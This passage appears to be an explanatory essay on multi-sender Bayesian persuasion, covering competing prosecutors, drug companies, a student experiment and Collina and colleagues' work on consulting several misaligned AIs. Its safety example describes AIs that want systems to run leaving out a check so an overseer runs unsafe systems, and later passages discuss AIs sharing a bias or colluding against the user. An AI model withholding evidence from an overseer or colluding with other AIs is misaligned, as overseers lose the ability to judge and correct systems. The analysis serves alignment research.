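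Adding a third sender, or making two senders' interests more opposed, can only shorten the list of beliefs that pass. Certainty always stays on the list, because a sender can add to what the others reveal but can't take anything away. Full disclosure is therefore an equilibrium whenever there are at least two senders, even if none of them wants it. The receiver can count on full disclosure only if there are no other equilibria.

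### Senders who agree

Adding a second prosecutor need not help the judge. Neither prosecutor gains by revealing more when the judge's probability of guilt is 0 or 0.5, so the original rule, with its 60 convictions, is still an equilibrium. They could also end up at full disclosure, but only by failing to coordinate, since both prefer the original rule.

Even opponents may share an interest in withholding information. In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, a terrorist has confessed, and a judge must decide whether interrogators obtained the confession legally. Any evidence about their methods helps terrorists train to resist them, which neither lawyer wants. Suppose this concern has a weight of 16 in the model, where the verdict is worth 1 to each side. Neither lawyer adds evidence once the judge's probability that the confession was legal is at most 0.25 or at least 0.75. If her prior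 is 0.3, the least informative equilibrium moves her to 0.25 in 90% of cases and to 0.75 in the rest. She rules correctly 75% of the time, compared with 70% if she heard nothing.

Their advertising example has a similar result. Consumers learn whether two firms' products differ in quality, because the firms disagree about whether to reveal that. But consumers may not learn whether both products are good or both are bad, because both firms want them to believe that both are good.

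A second sender can also leave the receiver worse off. Suppose two senders both want the receiver to learn the answer to an important question but stay unsure about a trivial one. If both reveal only the trivial answer, neither can keep it from her by staying silent, because the other still reveals it, and adding the important answer no longer benefits either sender. The receiver then learns only the trivial answer, while a single sender would have told her the important one.

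### Senders who cannot add to each other's evidence

The defence lawyer could upset the prosecutor's plan only by testing the same defendants. A companion paper by Gentzkow and Kamenica, *Competition in Persuasion* (2016), shows what can happen when one sender can't test what the other tests. Two companies each sell a drug that works for any given patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy that drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can reveal which patients its own drug works for, or reveal nothing.

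| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals everything | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The entries are the shares of patients who buy from company 1 and company 2. Whatever its rival does, each company sells more by revealing nothing, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal everything, because sceptical patients would then start to buy. If each company could also test its rival's drug, it would, and full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

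Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the exact condition that rules out this kind of failure. Whatever the other senders reveal, each sender must be able to produce alone any more informative outcome that the group could produce together. Collusion can then never be more informative than competition, whatever the senders want. Without this condition, collusion is more informative for some sender preferences.

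Companies that can report only on their own products don't meet this condition, but they may reveal more when there are many of them. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) studies identical senders who each disclose information about the quality of their own proposal. They disclose more as their number grows, but disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many senders.

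The condition also doesn't cover every way competition can fail. If evidence is hard to gather, each sender may leave the work to the others. If senders take turns, one may keep quiet for fear of what a rival would reveal in response. A sender might also bury a rival's evidence under useless messages. The model excludes this by assuming that the receiver can process everything without effort. Kartik and colleagues find other communication games in which more senders can harm the receiver.

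Even senders with exactly opposed interests may not reveal the whole state. In 2020, Ravindran and Cui showed that such senders reveal it in every equilibrium if their payoffs meet a condition called global nonlinearity. Collina and colleagues point out that, with an ordinary receiver, this condition requires a different best action for every state, so it fails whenever there are more states than actions.

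The overseer in the safety example has two actions, but a system can be in any of seven states, since it is either safe or has one of six flaws. Suppose one AI wants systems to run, another wants them shut down, and both can carry out any check. They will reveal whether each system is safe, but neither gains by revealing which flaw an unsafe one has. The overseer still decides correctly every time, though an engineer who had to repair an unsafe system would want to know which flaw it has.

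### Two human senders

In an experiment with 105 students, Wu and Ye tested competition by adding a second sender to their urn game, in which 30% of the balls are red. The first sender still wants the receiver to guess red and has the same three detectors. The second sender, who earns money if the receiver guesses blue, sees the first sender's detector and signal before responding. The second sender's noisy detector mirrors the first sender's, signaling blue for every blue ball and 20% of red ones.

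In theory, the first sender should now choose full disclosure. The noisy detector would signal red in 44 cases out of 100, but the second sender could respond with the other noisy detector, which would signal blue in 20 of those cases. Only 6 of those 20 balls would be red, so the receiver should guess blue for all 20. That would leave the first sender with 24 guesses of red, fewer than the 30 from full disclosure.

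Receivers benefited from the second sender, guessing correctly 93% of the time compared with 86% when there was only one. A perfect Bayesian who saw the same reports would have been right 95.6% of the time with two senders and 87.9% with one. But the first sender chose full disclosure only 34% of the time. The noisy detector was still the most popular choice at 48%, down from 66% without competition.

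About three quarters of the additional information came from the second sender's own reports, and a quarter from the first sender being more precise. The first sender had little reason to be more precise, because the other players made mistakes. After a red signal from the noisy detector, the second sender chose the best response only 56% of the time. When the two noisy detectors disagreed, receivers guessed red 23% of the time, though blue was more likely. As a result, the noisy detector earned the first sender about as much as full disclosure. More capable opponents would probably punish vagueness more reliably.

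### Several misaligned AIs

AI companies are rivals, but they are unlikely to have exactly opposite interests. Collina and colleagues therefore ask when a user can do well by consulting several AIs, none of which shares her goals. As before, each AI's fixed weights commit it to a conversation rule that the user knows. She may also have information that the AIs don't. The AIs' goals concern what the user does, unlike in debate, an older proposal for making AI safer, where two AIs argue and each one's only goal is to be declared the winner.

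Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the AIs' payoffs (a point in the payoffs' convex hull), plus a constant if necessary, is within ε of the user's payoff for every action in every state.

Their example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies, each rewarded both for helping patients and for getting its sponsor's drug prescribed. Suppose there are three companies with one drug each, and an AI's payoff is the benefit to the patient, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the three payoffs is the benefit to the patient plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes. This constant doesn't affect which drug is best, so the average payoff matches the doctor's preferences exactly, even though no single AI's payoff does.

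To see why this helps her, suppose the AIs' rules give the doctor an expected payoff of 0.5, while a perfectly aligned AI would give her 0.6. If one of the three switched to the aligned AI's rule, she would use that AI and get 0.6. The AIs' average payoff changes by the same amount as hers, so it would also rise by 0.1, and at least one AI would gain. That AI would want to make the switch itself, so the original rules were not an equilibrium.

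This argument works only if the outcome is the same whichever AI switches, and the three main theorems ensure this in different ways. If the average matches the user's payoff only to within ε, her guarantee falls by 2ε.

| How the user deals with the AIs | Assumption besides the convex-hull condition | Guarantee in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| She can consult them all, and she converses and acts optimally | A single aligned AI could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the AIs know | The payoff from that best action, minus 2ε |
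| She talks to them all, always states her honest estimates, and chooses better actions more often but not always | Her information and the AIs' are substitutes, so each is less useful to someone who has the other | The payoff from the best action, minus 2ε, an estimation error and a loss from her imperfect choices |
| She evaluates them all, then uses only the one that is best for her | None | What a perfectly aligned AI would give her, minus 2ε |

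The second guarantee is weak for conversations of realistic length. With two actions and a 1% chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement, the formula requires about 600 trillion rounds to reduce one part of the estimation error to 0.1. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The third result seems the most useful, because people and companies often do try several AIs and then choose one. That result still requires the user to evaluate the AIs accurately, and a test with a missing check could mislead her too.

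The convex-hull condition is sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary. The two lawyers who care only about the verdict reveal everything, even though they don't meet the condition, because no average of their payoffs depends on whether the defendant is guilty. In Collina and colleagues' courtroom example, both lawyers also care about justice. The prosecutor gets 2 for convicting a guilty defendant and 1 for convicting an innocent one, while the defence lawyer gets 2 for acquitting an innocent defendant and 1 for acquitting a guilty one. The sum of their payoffs matches the judge's exactly.

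This example shows that consulting several senders isn't enough if the senders ignore each other. Two thirds of the defendants are guilty, so a prosecutor who thinks he is the only sender investigates nothing. A defence lawyer who thinks the same pools half of the guilty with all of the innocent, and the judge acquits that whole group. She is right two thirds of the time, no more often than if she had convicted everyone without evidence. If the lawyers took each other into account, she would always be right.

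### How well can an average of AIs match a person?

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of several AIs comes closer to a user's preferences than any single AI does. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini played the user and scored 1,000 ethical scenarios as "an everyday person with common sense". Another model rephrased this prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again with each version. The best weighted average of the 100 sets of scores had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single set. In a similar test with films, the target was the average rating by real viewers, and the error fell by about 71%. The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

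They also compared the opinions of nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion polls. The best combination of models, using weights that could add up to any total, consistently matched people better than the best single model did. The error generally fell as they added models.

These tests support the idea that a group of AIs can match the user better than any of its members. But they measure the average error, while ε is the largest error across all actions and states, which could be much bigger. In the ethics test, the simulated user ran on the same model as the AIs. None of the AIs was trying to influence anyone.

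In a separate simulation, up to six competing senders started with the rules they would choose as monopolists, then took turns proposing rules that were better for themselves and for the user. She used whichever rule was best for her. Her payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum, even in the worst equilibrium the researchers found, and in most cases it rose significantly when a second sender joined. The theorem already guarantees the minimum, so the more informative finding is that she usually did better. The simulation used small payoff tables, and no language model had to design a rule.

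### What if the AIs share a bias or collude?

Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, in which case none of the three AIs gets its bonus. Their average payoff then favours prescribing some drug by 0.1, and no choice of weights can remove this bias. The smallest possible ε is 0.05, so the theorems guarantee only that she loses no more than 0.1. Competition protects her from being steered towards one company's drug, but not from being steered towards prescribing some drug rather than none.

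Collina and colleagues offer another reason to expect the average to be close to the user's preferences. If developers aim for perfect alignment and miss at random, their errors should cancel out. The proof assumes that each AI's errors are independent of the others' and average to zero. Even then, a market would need about 1,000 AIs for a 95% chance of an ε of 0.05 in a problem with two actions and two states.

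Their film test suggests that errors are not always independent in this way. The simple average of all 100 versions did worse than the best single version. If the errors had been independent and averaged zero, they should have mostly cancelled out. All 100 versions came from the same underlying model, so the result may be weak evidence about AIs from different companies. But those AIs may also have similar training data, and their developers may reward them for similar things.

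Suppose two AIs in the safety example both want systems to run. Like the two prosecutors, they can both leave out the sixth check, and neither gains by adding it. The overseer still runs 10 unsafe systems, and adding more AIs with the same goal need not change that. If all the AIs share the same bias, the user may be no better off than with one sender. Yachbes and Tardos study the one-sender case, where her guarantee is much weaker.

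Collusion is less of a threat if the convex-hull condition holds exactly. Any agreement that leaves the user worse off than she would be with an aligned AI must then lower the weighted average of the AIs' payoffs, so at least one AI must be worse off too. But the AIs can all gain from such an agreement if they share a bias, as when all three drug companies profit from more prescriptions. They might also all gain by trading favours across many decisions, because the weights that match the user's preferences in one decision may not match them in another.

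The theorems also assume that the AIs reach an equilibrium, but *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (Hossain and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding one can be computationally intractable. Hossain and colleagues also trained neural networks to look for approximate equilibria in which no sender gains much from a small change to its rule, and found some that are better for the senders than full disclosure. Collina and colleagues add that cheap talk may become a more suitable model as AI agents change over time and stop behaving like fixed rules.

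*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the model to many users with different goals. It compares providers that can tailor their rules to each user with providers that must offer everyone the same rules. Tailoring can help users when providers compete, whereas a single sender can use it to exploit each receiver's threshold.

An overseer who controls what AIs are rewarded for could create opposition by rewarding a second AI for every system she shuts down. The second AI would have the same role as the defence lawyer, and the first could no longer gain by leaving out the sixth check. This works only if the second AI knows about that check, has to report its results truthfully and actually wants the reward. Two copies of the same model might fail the first condition, because if one copy doesn't know how to test for a flaw, the other probably doesn't either.
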